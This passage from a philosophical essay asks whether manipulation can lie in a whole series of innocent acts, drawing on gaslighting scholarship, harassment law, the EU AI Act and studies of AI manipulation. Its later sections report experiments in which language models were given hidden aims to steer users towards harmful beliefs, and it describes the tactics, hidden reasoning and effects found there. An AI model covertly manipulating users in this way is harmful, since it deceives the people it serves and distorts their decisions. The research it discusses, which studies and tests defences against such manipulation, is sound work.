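Philosophers' judgements about Vera might differ from those of people who have never read a definition of manipulation. No published study appears to have asked ordinary people whether a sequence is manipulative and compared their answers with their judgements of its single acts. In the experiments on requests, researchers counted who agreed but didn't ask whether the sequence had manipulated them. Genschow's article ends with the statement that fundraisers and salespeople are "using sound science to manipulate you", but this is a psychologist's remark about a technique, not evidence of how most people would judge it.

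Researchers could test this with Vera's messages. One group would read one of the eight messages each, without any background. A second group would do the same but also learn about the other seven messages and her aim. Both groups would say whether their message was manipulative. A third group would read the whole conversation, knowing her aim, and say whether the conversation was manipulative. If the first group judged none of the messages manipulative but the second group judged some of them to be, the results would fit the context claim. If neither group judged any message manipulative but the third group judged the conversation manipulative, the results would fit the non-compositional claim.

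The third group would also have to judge each message separately. Suppose 10% of readers object to each of the eight messages, independently of the others. Then about 57% of readers (1 − 0.9⁸) would object to at least one. The researchers might find that most readers call the conversation manipulative and few object to any particular message, even though every reader who called it manipulative had objected to at least one message.

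## Patterns as wrongs in abuse research and in law

Researchers who study abuse and lawyers who define offences have long had to decide when several small acts make one serious wrong. Their answers show how people define a wrong that can last for months, and what problems arise when they try to apply the definition, though they don't directly settle whether Vera manipulated Tom.

### Gaslighting

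Gaslighting means, roughly, making someone doubt their own judgement. The name comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to make his wife believe she is going mad. A review in the London Review of Books, *I suppose I must have*, describes how the husband, Gregory, does this to his wife, Paula, in the 1944 film. He hides his own watch in her handbag and pretends to find it there. He moves a painting and convinces her that she moved it. He claims a letter she read aloud to him never existed. In the end she stops protesting and supposes she must have done these things.

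In an influential 2014 account, the philosopher Kate Abramson describes gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which someone tries, consciously or not, to make another person feel that her reactions, memories or beliefs are groundless, and typically crazy. In Abramson's view, gaslighters can't tolerate even the possibility that their target will disagree with them, so they try to destroy the target's standing to disagree.

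Abramson's 2024 book *On Gaslighting* opens with a list of remarks such as "That's crazy" and "I was just joking!" The review *Be afraid, be very afraid* (2024) comments that no remark on the list captures gaslighting by itself, and quotes Abramson's statement that it typically "involves multiple incidents that take place over long stretches of time". This allows for exceptions, and one of her main examples is a single conversation from the film *Pat and Mike*. Pat, a golfer, has just narrowly lost a tournament. Her fiancé Collier suggests that she has worked long enough, offers to take charge, tells her to be careful how she thinks it over, and opens his newspaper.

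Abramson also relies on long patterns to answer the objection that her account is too extreme for everyday cases. Few people who say "you're overreacting" want to destroy anyone's mind. Manne (2023) reports in *Moral Gaslighting* that Abramson replies that if we follow everyday cases over a long time, we'll find that they do have the structure she describes.

Manne denies that a pattern of gaslighting must work towards destroying the victim's whole perspective, as Abramson claims. She describes a woman who suspected that her partner had started drinking again after giving it up. When the woman told him so, he blamed his slurred speech on past trauma and said her mistrust might make him drink again. She doubted her judgement and her character for months, until he admitted the truth. Manne counts this as gaslighting, although he wanted to protect one lie and wasn't trying to destroy her whole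 perspective. Manne still accepts that gaslighting can be a pattern, since her own example lasts for months.

Manne defines gaslighting as a process of making someone feel fundamentally defective, morally or rationally, for having a mental state she is entitled to. Nobody has to intend this. For example, Rob, an actor, remembered breaking his arm as a child, but his parents, brother and sister all told him he hadn't. His mother said that as a nurse she would have remembered, and his brother accused Rob of stealing his role as the one with the broken arms. They had sincerely forgotten, and hospital records later proved Rob right.

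Abramson would probably not call this gaslighting unless at least one member of Rob's family had, even unconsciously, the aim she describes. She also denies that social structures can gaslight anyone, because she thinks that idea hides who is responsible. The London Review of Books disagrees, arguing that the wider use of the word helps people recognise the same behaviour in companies and governments. If Manne is right about Rob, several people can gaslight someone without a plan, which gives some support to the view that Tom's eight uncoordinated colleagues might manipulate him. However, Rob's relatives all contradicted him about the same thing, whereas the colleagues' messages only happened to point the same way.

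### One remark or an ongoing project

Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, says that a gaslighter typically has an ongoing project of convincing his victim that she can't trust her own judgement, and uses the results on particular occasions to get his way. Once Paula believes that her memory is failing, Gregory can dismiss the footsteps she hears in the attic by saying that she is imagining things. The same words from a stranger would have little effect. Spear adds that gaslighting works only if the victim trusts the gaslighter, including his ability to see how things are.

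This explains why a single remark can be gaslighting and still depend on a pattern. The remark relies on self-doubt that earlier remarks produced, so a critic who read only its words would miss most of its effect. But Spear's analysis fits the context claim as well as any stronger one, since we can fault the remark once we know about the project.

Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, defends an account of gaslighting that applies to one communication at a time. Suppose A tells B something which, if true, would give B good reason to think she lacks competence in some area. B knows this, and A is in a position to know it. A doesn't know that what he says is true, or that B is incompetent, and B gives his word significant weight. B must then either doubt herself or conclude that someone she trusts is unreliable, or worse. On this account, A has gaslit her, whatever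 he intended beyond telling her this one thing.

In his simplest example, a single remark is enough to count as gaslighting. If you are looking at a large yellow vase in good light and someone tries to convince you that it is blue, he is gaslighting you, because a person with normal eyesight doesn't make that mistake even once. Telling a palaeontologist that her theory about dinosaurs is implausible isn't gaslighting, because competent palaeontologists are sometimes wrong.

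The account fits Gregory's method less well. People with good memories lose things too, so one missing brooch is weak evidence against Paula's memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a hundred has an unreliable memory, and that such a person loses something valuable in half of all weeks, while other people do so in one week in ten. The odds that Paula's memory is unreliable start at 1 to 99, and each week with a loss multiplies them by five, so after *n* such weeks in a row they are 5ⁿ to 99. The probability is about 5% after one week, 56% after three and 97% after five. No single loss gives her good reason to distrust her memory, but the series does, as long as she doesn't know that Gregory is faking the losses.

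A defender of the one-remark account can reply that "You've lost it again" in week five is itself a strong challenge, because Paula remembers the previous four weeks. That seems right, but then the strength of the challenge depends on the series. Gregory also deceives her every week, so his series is not an example of a manipulative whole with innocent parts.

A piece in the London Review of Books begins with a shorter series of acts, the first of which looks kind. In the television drama *Bad Sisters*, John Paul doesn't want his wife Grace to go swimming with her sisters on Christmas Day. He brings her a glass of champagne, and minutes later he pretends to be shocked that she means to drive after drinking it. Grace texts her sisters that it is her own fault. Bringing your wife champagne isn't normally manipulative, but John Paul's later remark would have had no force without the drink. So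 one step can depend on another even in a series that lasts only minutes.

*Normative Isolation* (Bagnoli 2023) treats gaslighting as a form of domination that combines several strategies that reinforce one another. That would make it hard to assess a single strategy on its own, let alone a single remark. But this account also distinguishes gaslighting from much ordinary manipulation. Vera never suggests that Tom can't judge for himself, and even proposes that he list the pros and cons, so she doesn't gaslight him on any of these accounts.

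### What the use of a word can show

A 2025 article in the *Journal of Family Violence* found that researchers disagree about whether gaslighting must be intentional, must be repeated, or must cause self-doubt. Philosophers disagree about the same questions. On Kirk-Giannini's account, gaslighting requires neither repetition nor an intention to undermine, and the victim may trust herself and lose trust in the speaker instead. Manne says that someone can be the target of gaslighting without becoming its victim, so a failed attempt can still count as gaslighting.

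The dictionary definition of gaslighting doesn't settle whether it requires a pattern. Merriam-Webster defines it as happening "usually over an extended period of time", but "usually" allows for exceptions, just as a war can be over in an hour even though most last longer than a day. Kirk-Giannini also points out in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* that a dictionary can put too much or too little into a definition.

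Interviews have a similar limit. Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* draws on 122 interviews with people who described their own experience as gaslighting. One of them, called Chandra in the article, said her husband deliberately paid bills late and blamed her when the lights went off. Over time his insults made her doubt her own perception of her life. Such interviews are good evidence of what people mean when they say they were gaslighted, and of what often goes with it. But researchers who select people for using the word won't hear from those who suffered the same treatment and called it something else, or who thought a single remark was too minor to mention.

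Usage is therefore good evidence that many people count long patterns as gaslighting. It is weaker evidence that gaslighting requires repetition, especially now that people apply the word to politicians, oil companies and ordinary disagreements. Even if gaslighting did require repetition, manipulation in general might not, because one kind of manipulation can have requirements that other kinds lack.

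### Offences made of several acts

Legislators can avoid part of this dispute by defining the words in a statute. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment of another person if the person pursuing it knows or ought to know that it is harassment. If there is only one victim, section 7 requires conduct on "at least two occasions".

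The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions but leaves the court to decide whether the incidents form a course of conduct. In *Lau v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court held that two incidents about four months apart did not. It said that the fewer the incidents and the further apart they are, the less likely they are to amount to harassment.

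In *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors* (2011), Lord Justice Rix concluded that the course of conduct must have the quality of harassment, but the individual incidents in it need not. He gave the examples of walking past someone's door and of phoning someone and hanging up without speaking. Either act may be neutral when done once but may be harassment when repeated.

This nearly establishes the non-compositional claim. But as with nagging, a defender of the context claim can find fault with the tenth silent call, because by then the caller knew how frightened the victim was. The Act doesn't specify whether the wrong lies in the individual calls or only in the pattern, and a judge can convict the caller without deciding.

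The Act also deals sensibly with cases involving several people. Someone ought to have known that his conduct was harassment if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think it was. If eight people each ring a woman once and none knows about the others, none has pursued a course of conduct against her. But if one person gets the other seven to ring, their calls count as his conduct too. Vera's polite messages to Tom wouldn't be harassment in law, because they don't alarm or distress him enough. Still, the Act makes the same distinction we did between colleagues who write by coincidence and colleagues whom Vera has secretly recruited.

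Deborah Tuerkheimer, an American law professor and former prosecutor, argued in 2004 that criminal law misdescribes domestic violence by dividing it into incidents. A prosecutor charges a man with one assault on one evening, and the court may exclude evidence about the rest of the relationship as irrelevant or unfair to him. The jury hears about a shove, which may look minor, but little about the years when he controlled where his partner went, whom she saw and how she spent money. Much of this control may not be a crime, although it may explain why the shove frightened her so much. Tuerkheimer proposed an offence that covers the course of conduct by which one partner gains power over the other.

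Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 created an offence of this kind in England and Wales. It applies to someone who "repeatedly or continuously" behaves in a controlling or coercive way towards a person with whom he is "personally connected", such as a partner or relative. The behaviour must have a serious effect on her, and he must know, or ought to know, that it will. Prosecutors can prove a serious effect by showing that the behaviour made her fear violence on at least two occasions, or that it caused her serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed her everyday life.

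A husband can ask his wife once where she has been, or ask to see a receipt, without doing anything wrong. If he asks every day and she gives up seeing friends because she dreads his questions, the court can consider their combined effect. This answers much of Tuerkheimer's criticism, because the prosecutor no longer has to find one question bad enough by itself. But section 76 doesn't cover every relationship. It wouldn't apply to Vera and Tom, who are only colleagues, however badly she treated him.

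Neither law requires a plan. A jealous man who never decided to control his partner, but lost his temper whenever she went out, can commit the offence under section 76 if he ought to have known how his behaviour would affect her. These laws support a plan-based account of manipulation less than they might seem to, because the court can judge the pattern mainly by what the person did, what he knew and how his behaviour affected the victim.

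### When a breach made of many acts occurs

Because legal claims have time limits, courts must decide when a pattern took place. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the railway company Amtrak, complained of racial harassment and discrimination going back several years. The law gave him 300 days from the "unlawful employment practice" to file a charge, but some of the acts were older than that.

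The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished complaints about discrete acts from complaints about a hostile work environment. A discrete act, such as firing someone or refusing to promote them, happens on a particular day, and the 300-day time limit starts then. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a hostile work environment "cannot be said to occur on any particular day", and that "a single act of harassment may not be actionable on its own." If at least one act that contributes to the hostile environment falls within the time limit, a court may hold the employer liable for the whole period.

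Thomas illustrated this with an employee who suffers such acts on days 1 to 100 and again on day 401. The early acts still count if the last act belongs to the same hostile environment, but not if it is unrelated or if the employer did something in the meantime that ended the earlier environment. In Morgan's case, the acts before and after the cutoff were sufficiently connected because they were of the same type, came fairly often and involved the same managers.

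Four of the nine justices disagreed with this part of the decision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that a hostile environment is more than a list of acts, but she would have treated each day of exposure as a separate occurrence, so that a worker could recover only for the days within the time limit. So people can agree that a wrong is a pattern and still divide it into days when they need to.

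Several workers can create a hostile environment without coordinating, and their employer can be liable if it knew or should have known about it and did nothing. This is the closest these laws come to the scattered version of Vera's story, but the court blames the employer for failing to act and doesn't treat the workers as though they had shared a plan.

International law has the most explicit rule about timing. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Article 15 covers a series of actions or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs with the act that, together with the others, "is sufficient to constitute the wrongful act". The breach then "extends over the entire period", starting with the first act in the series.

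Suppose a country must not systematically discriminate against foreign companies, and a tribunal decides that twelve refused licences are enough to show a system. Under Article 15, the breach occurs with the twelfth refusal but is then treated as having lasted since the first. We could date the wrong in Vera's forty messages the same way if we could find the message that completes the series.

The commission's commentary also distinguishes what makes an act wrongful from what someone needs in order to prove it. A single act of racial discrimination by a state is wrongful, although it may take evidence of many similar acts to show that it was discriminatory. Similarly, Tom might need all eight messages to discover Vera's purpose, and then conclude that message two was manipulative when she sent it. Needing a series to recognise manipulation therefore doesn't prove that manipulation is a property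 of the series.

| Rule | How many acts | What joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, 1997 Act | At least two occasions | Enough of a link to make one course of conduct |
| Controlling or coercive behaviour, 2015 Act | No fixed number, but repeated or continuous | The relationship, and the serious effect on the victim |
| Hostile work environment | No fixed number; one very serious act may be enough | The type of act, how often it happened and who did it |
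| Composite breach, Article 15 | Depends on the obligation | The obligation, which defines the series |

### Fair notice, proof and the number of offences

People should be able to know in advance what the law forbids, and that is harder when the offence is a pattern of conduct. Someone who rings a former partner for the second time may not know whether the call will amount to harassment. Section 76 doesn't set a minimum number of incidents to guide him. The best reply is that he knows about his earlier calls and can consider how they look together before he makes another. This is similar to the forbidden-step argument about Vera's eighth message. The reply is less reassuring when the boundary is vague, although a person who stops well before it won't break the law.

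Patterns also raise a problem of proof, because jurors can agree that enough acts occurred without agreeing on which ones. Suppose a prosecutor describes six silent phone calls and must prove two. Four jurors are sure only about the first and second calls, four only about the third and fourth, and four only about the fifth and sixth. All twelve believe that there were two calls, but no more than four are sure about any one call. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem under a law against running a drug business through a "continuing series of violations". It held that jurors must agree on which violations made up the series, partly because they might otherwise convict someone for a bad reputation.

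In *Richardson*, each part of the series was already a crime, so the jurors knew what they had to agree about. Their task would be harder if the parts were innocent and only the pattern was criminal. Tom's friends could disagree about which messages were meant to mislead him and still all be sure that Vera misled him. They might be judging a subtle campaign sensibly, or they might have decided that they disliked her and found reasons afterwards.

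Even when a court knows everything that happened, it must still decide how many offences someone has committed. *Crimes and Punishments* (Torrengo and Varzi, 2006) begins with a driver who does 150 km/h where the limit is 130. Two speed cameras catch him, so he gets two fines, and a third camera would have led to a third fine. If the police could measure his speed at every instant, it seems he could get infinitely many fines for one metre of road.

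The puzzle arises because speeding is an activity, like walking. Someone who walks for an hour also walks for the first half of that hour, so there is no natural unit to count. Climbing a mountain is an accomplishment, which ends at the top and doesn't contain smaller climbs of the same mountain, so we can count how many times someone has climbed it. Reaching the top is an achievement, which happens at an instant, and we can count achievements too.

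Counting each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence would be unfair, because a driver who speeds through a whole town without slowing down would get one fine, while a driver who speeds briefly three times would get three. Torrengo and Varzi conclude that how to count extended actions depends on context and convention. The police choose how many cameras to install, and no further fact makes one number of offences correct.

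Torrengo and Varzi also discuss people who stop early. If someone walks almost all the way across a street that he must not cross and then turns back, we would still expect him to get a fine, even though he hasn't crossed it. Similarly, leaving the cores would hardly excuse Adam and Eve for eating the forbidden apples. Torrengo and Varzi explain that such rules name a complete action, but we usually understand them to forbid the activity that leads to it. If "don't manipulate Tom" works in this way, Vera may already have broken the rule when she was interrupted after two messages, although she never got Tom to withdraw.

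Manipulating someone is partly like an accomplishment and partly like an activity. Getting Tom to withdraw is an accomplishment that is complete when he withdraws. Working on him for ten weeks is more like an activity, but not every part of it has to be manipulation in the way that every part of a walk is walking. Harassment under the 1997 Act can't be divided into ever smaller parts that are each harassment, since one occasion doesn't count.

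However, the minimum doesn't determine how many courses of conduct there were. If any two harassing calls could form a course, forty calls would yield 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2). Convicting someone of 780 offences would be absurd, and prosecutors can avoid this by charging one continuing course. That convention is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many wrongs the caller committed. Tom's feeling that Vera manipulated him once, rather than eight times, may likewise reflect a convenient way to count.

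Courts apply laws about patterns by using minimum numbers of acts, factors that connect one act with another, and questions about what the person knew. So nobody can reject a definition of manipulation as unusable just because it refers to whole series. But a legislature can attach legal consequences to almost any total. A country may tax people as residents if they stay for 183 days in a year, though no single day makes them residents, and we wouldn't infer anything from this about the nature of residence before the tax law existed. Parliament may also require two occasions simply because one unpleasant call is too minor a wrong to take to court. Each call could then still be wrong, as the accumulation claim implies.

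### The European ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause someone to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

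The ban applies to what people do with a system, and the system's techniques determine whether it is covered. A particular output is only part of the evidence about those techniques and their effects. A company therefore couldn't defend itself merely by showing that every message from its chatbot was true and polite, and a regulator could rely on a single nasty message only if it was enough to meet the conditions about distorted behaviour and harm.

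It is less clear how long a technique can be. A false claim that an offer ends tonight is a technique that fits into one sentence. Choosing eight true messages so that a user overestimates the drawbacks of a job also seems to be a technique, and nothing in the ban's wording excludes it. Recital 29 of the Act, which helps to explain the ban, mentions harms that may be "accumulated over time". That supports looking at one or more whole conversations, but the recital refers only to harm accumulating and leaves open whether harmless outputs can add up to manipulation.

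The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. One technique they describe is using a system to tailor persuasive messages to a person's data or vulnerabilities. The tailoring may not be visible in any one message, and a reader would have to compare that message with what the system sent to other people.

The guidelines also consider systems that learn to manipulate because of their training data or because manipulation led to better feedback. According to recital 29, the provider needn't have intended the significant harm. So if a chatbot had learned Vera's rule of saying whatever works, the company could break the law even if nobody there had planned any of its conversations. The ban therefore depends less on human plans than most of the philosophical definitions do, though the word "purposefully" leaves room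 for dispute about what a system's purpose is.

Counting breaches would be difficult here too. A company places a system on the market once, but the system may hold a million conversations, some lasting months. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it matters whether a company has committed one breach or many. As with the speeding driver, the count will probably depend partly on convention.

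Tom can't repeat the fortnight to find out what Vera would have written if he had answered coldly, but a regulator with access to a system can restart the conversation and give different answers. The system may respond differently on each run, so a few repetitions wouldn't reveal its whole strategy, but they could show how it responds to some answers that weren't given in the original conversation.

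## What recorded conversations with AI systems show

Researchers can record thousands of conversations with a language model, and they often know the model's aim because they gave it one. These records are a natural place to look for a conversation that is manipulative as a whole even though no single turn is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* and *CogManip* study manipulation over several turns. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people resist a manipulative model better when the chat window marks its tactics.

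| | *The Hidden Puppet Master* | *CogManip* | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,035, each with a different person | 13,000, between 13 models and a simulated user | 488, each with a different person |
| Length | 5 to 10 exchanges | 4 exchanges | 7 to 10 messages from the person |
| The model's aim | Hidden in four of six conditions | Hidden in every conversation | Hidden and harmful in every conversation |
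| What gets a label | The tactic in each reply | Fifteen strategies, each tied to a sentence | The tactic in each reply |
| Measure of effect | Belief before and after | A judge's estimate of the user's resistance | Belief before and after |

### A hidden aim and a menu of tactics

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. In some conditions, the model secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. In others, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit them, and in two it had no hidden aim and gave balanced advice.

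The study defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities and steers them away from rational thinking. This definition draws on the work of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum and is close to theirs. But the study doesn't require every listed feature to be present, which brings it closer to the views of Ackerman and Cohen. It also separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong, so a model that secretly encourages healthy habits still counts as manipulative.

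The aim applies to the whole conversation, but each of the study's seventeen tactics fits into a single reply. Freedman and Fraser used two phone calls three days apart for the foot-in-the-door technique, whereas the study's example is a single remark that calls a full programme a big commitment and suggests a free trial instead. Its example of gaslighting is the question "Are you sure that's really what you want?" Researchers using a list like this can't record a technique that exists only across several replies.

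The paper doesn't report how often the model chose to use no tactic. Even a conversation without any tactics wouldn't show that a conversation can be manipulative without a manipulative turn. The model's instructions tell it to steer towards the hidden aim throughout, to answer alternatives by explaining why its own option is better, and to bring the conversation back if it drifts. A reply marked "no tactic" may still do any of this. A defender of the context claim can call such a reply manipulative because of its purpose, as they would Vera's question about sleep.

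The model also resembles adaptive Vera more than planned Vera. It has a fixed aim, but the researchers draw the available tactics at random, so it can't arrange them in advance and has to use the ones it gets.

Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes conversations with a neutral assistant. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful aim, which is better evidence that the hidden aim mattered. The researchers measured belief only at the start and the end, so they can't tell which replies changed it. No one received the same replies from a model without the hidden aim, so the study had no equivalent of friendly Vera.

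The researchers then had GPT-4o apply several existing tests for manipulation and persuasion to the conversations. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness was reliably correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was weak (.14). On Noggle's 1996 definition, an attempt can be manipulative and have no effect, so the other tests could detect manipulation without predicting the size of the change. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who, like Barnhill, counts only successful influence, because they would need tests that measure what happened to the target.

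Two people who rated conversations with an AI system agreed more about whole conversations than about single turns. When they labelled the tactic in each of 98 turns, they chose the same label 55% of the time. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When they rated 17 whole conversations, agreement was 0.80 for how strongly the model pursued a hidden aim and 0.61 for how manipulative it was. But 17 conversations are very few, and choosing one of many labels is harder than giving a mark from one to five.

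### Scoring the plan behind each reply

*CogManip* looks for the plan directly. Its 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, consumer choices, life planning, civic questions and rules with unclear limits. Another model plays the user, with an assigned personality and weaknesses. In each turn, the model being tested first writes its thoughts, which the user doesn't see, and then its reply. A language model acting as judge reads both.

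The benchmark defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that bypasses or interferes with a person's deliberation to serve the manipulator's predefined goals. This definition includes both hidden influence and intention, but the scoring rule depends mostly on intention. If the model plans a move in its thoughts and carries it out in its reply, the judge must give it at least a low score, even if the move is one extra sympathetic sentence or a suggestion that looks neutral. Vera's question about sleep would get at least a low score if she explained its purpose in her notes.

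This scoring rule applies the inheritance argument. It may be a sensible way to catch subtle influence, but the benchmark can't show that a planned manipulation was made of innocent steps, because the plan is enough to make each step count as manipulative. The judge is also told to watch for a strategy that begins in the first turn and takes effect in the third. The results still record such a strategy as a score with supporting sentences, and the total is the sum of the fifteen scores.

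The benchmark's only measure of the whole dialogue is an index of the user's resistance, from 0 for complete capitulation to 1 for full independence. The judge compares how the user understands the problem at the start and at the end. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, the index correlated at −.89 with the total manipulation score.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this seemingly strong evidence that manipulation works. First, the same judge gives both scores after reading the same dialogue, so one score could affect the other. Second, the simulated user's instructions give it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the model touches on a weakness, so part of the effect is built into the experiment. Third, a good argument can also change how someone understands a problem. Socrates's pupil in the *Meno* comes to think about squares quite differently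 without capitulating to anyone.

*CogManip* also reports that strategies tend to come in stages. Blurring concepts and agreeing with the user's mistakes are more common early on, invented facts and false authority in the middle, and dependence and emotional blackmail towards the end. These are averages over many dialogues, so they don't show whether single conversations follow this course, which would be good evidence of something like a plan running through them. The averages would show all three stages even if a third of the conversations contained only blurred concepts, in the first turn, another third only invented facts, in the third turn, and the rest only emotional blackmail, in the last turn.

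To check the judge's scores, 14 people scored 1,680 of the dialogues. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person marked, the correlation with the judge's scores was .46. That is well above chance, but people and the judge could still disagree about many individual conversations.

### Showing people the tactics as they talk

Smith and colleagues adapted the agent from *The Hidden Puppet Master*, kept only its harmful aims, and ran it on a different model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the rest saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and tags on the earlier replies that contained a tactic. They could open any tagged reply to see the name of the tactic, the phrase that used it and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics and aims across the whole conversation.

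People without these disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the belief the model was promoting, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Adjusted for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The study defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, which is another hidden-influence account. Under this definition, the steering can last the whole conversation. However, most of the labels in the window apply to single replies, and the summary mainly counts those labels. The researchers added the summary partly because small manipulative cues can build up over repeated exchanges, which is the accumulation claim.

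Knowing which disclosure protected people would help answer the question about Vera. The window revealed both the tactics in particular replies and the aim behind the conversation. If learning the aim were enough, the result would fit the idea that Vera conceals one thing for a fortnight and could end the concealment with one sentence. If people also needed the tags, that would suggest that single replies influence them in ways that knowing the aim doesn't reveal. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects because they tested everything together. The study also had no honest adviser with similar warnings for comparison, so the warnings might have made people resist any advice.

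The conversations also show how people object. The researchers sorted 1,927 messages from participants who saw the disclosures. About 40% of the messages showed no resistance. People disputed the content of what the model said in 28%, but challenged its motives in fewer than 5%, even though the window had just described those motives. So Tom may not be unusual if he argues about burnout instead of asking Vera what she wants. In an earlier round of 12 interviews, one person described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how."

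Before each reply, the agent chooses at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the window displays that choice as tags. The researchers had first tried to label tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale like the one above), and an automatic classifier scored at most 0.11 against their labels. This fits the view that the words of a message don't determine whether it is manipulative, though it could equally mean that the categories are hard to apply.

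### What a better test would need

None of the three studies identifies a conversation that is manipulative only as a whole, and their designs make it hard to find one. All three give the model a hidden aim, so a critic can trace the fault in any reply back to that aim. A better test would use conversations in which readers who know the aim and the history find no fault with any single reply, and would measure whether those readers still object to the whole conversation. It would also include a model that produced the same replies without the aim.

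Records of ordinary use could follow a person's changing views for months, whereas all three studies measured influence within one conversation. They would also show people who were free to leave whenever they liked. But Smith and colleagues point out that manipulation outside the laboratory is more often implicit, emerging from training rather than from an instruction to manipulate. A researcher may therefore have every word of a real conversation but no statement of the aim behind it, like Tom when he rereads Vera's messages.

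### Whose plan it is

Suppose a shop trains an assistant to favour the kinds of conversation that have ended in a sale. The assistant starts asking customers how they sleep, then telling them a true story about someone with back pain, and only then recommending an expensive mattress. Nobody at the shop chose these steps. A plan-based account of manipulation seems to require a planner, and it isn't obvious that there is one here.

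Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues ask in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, whether a machine can itself be a manipulator rather than a tool that people use to manipulate. They want to answer this without first settling whether machines have intentions. Their question also affects where we should look for the plan.

#### The system's written reasoning

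The most obvious place to look for a strategy is the text that some systems write before they reply. A line such as "Get her to think about her back first, then mention the price" reads like a plan. In *CogManip* the prompt requires the model to write this kind of text every turn, covering how the user is doing, whether the last approach worked and what to try next. Because the model reconsiders each time, the result is closer to adaptive Vera's policy than to a script of eight messages, and Bratman would still count that policy as an intention.

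The main objection is that the written reasoning may not be what drives the reply. The system generates both as text, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning accurately describes how the reply was produced. Davidson argued that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it, so the written reasoning explains the reply only if it helped cause it. The prompt in *CogManip* makes this harder to judge because it includes a hidden goal, the user's weaknesses and an instruction to write a strategy. A model that follows instructions will write one, whether or not it would otherwise have steered the user.

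Researchers could test whether the written reasoning affects the reply by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the reply changes. If they delete the sentence about the customer's back and the assistant asks about her sleep just as often, the sentence probably didn't produce the question. Until someone runs this test on a given system, its written plan is evidence about its behaviour, but it can mislead. A system might write something sinister and then give the advice it would have given anyway, or write something harmless and still steer the user. A judge who looks for strategies that are both planned and carried out would tend to miss the second case.

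#### The developer's or operator's plan

The objection matters less if the plan belongs to the people who build or run the system. In all three studies the researchers wrote the hidden aim, so we can identify it without knowing the model's reasoning. They left the wording of each reply to the model, but people often leave the details of a plan to others, as when someone decides on a holiday and lets a travel agent choose the hotel.

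The mattress shop is a harder case because it planned to sell mattresses but not to mislead anyone. If its managers read the conversations, notice what the assistant is doing and keep it running because sales are up, they have adopted the sequence as their own. If they never look, they are careless in Klenk's sense but have no manipulative plan. On a strict plan-based account, there would then be no manipulation, even though customers hear the same words in both cases.

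Some results in *CogManip* suggest that the operator's instructions explain only part of what a system does. The researchers gave two models extra instructions, either to respect the user's autonomy or to push for a particular outcome. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points out of 10 with the instruction to push and fell by 1.41 with the instruction to respect autonomy. For GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to the simulated user's resistance. Two operators with the same plan could therefore get quite different conversations, depending on how someone else had trained the model.

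#### A strategy fixed by training

A trained model has a strategy in a more literal sense than Vera does, because she may have no reply ready for some of Tom's answers. Given its instructions and any conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible reply, including in conversations that never take place. Researchers can sample those replies without trusting the model's written reasons, so the objection about written reasoning doesn't affect this option.

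Every chatbot has a strategy in this sense, even one that only gives train times, so we need a way to distinguish manipulative strategies from harmless ones. Pepp and colleagues propose a condition that could help. They argue that accounts such as Barnhill's, which define manipulation by its influence on the target, count too many things as manipulation. For example, if Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one, the mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her.

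Their solution is that a behaviour with a certain influence is manipulation only if its tendency to have that influence partly explains why it occurs. The mud's tendency to frighten people doesn't explain why it lies where it does. An advertising algorithm, by contrast, shows someone an advertisement partly because she is likely to click on it. The condition also rules out manipulation by any of Tom's eight colleagues, since the tendency of such messages to make people withdraw doesn't explain why any of them wrote to him.

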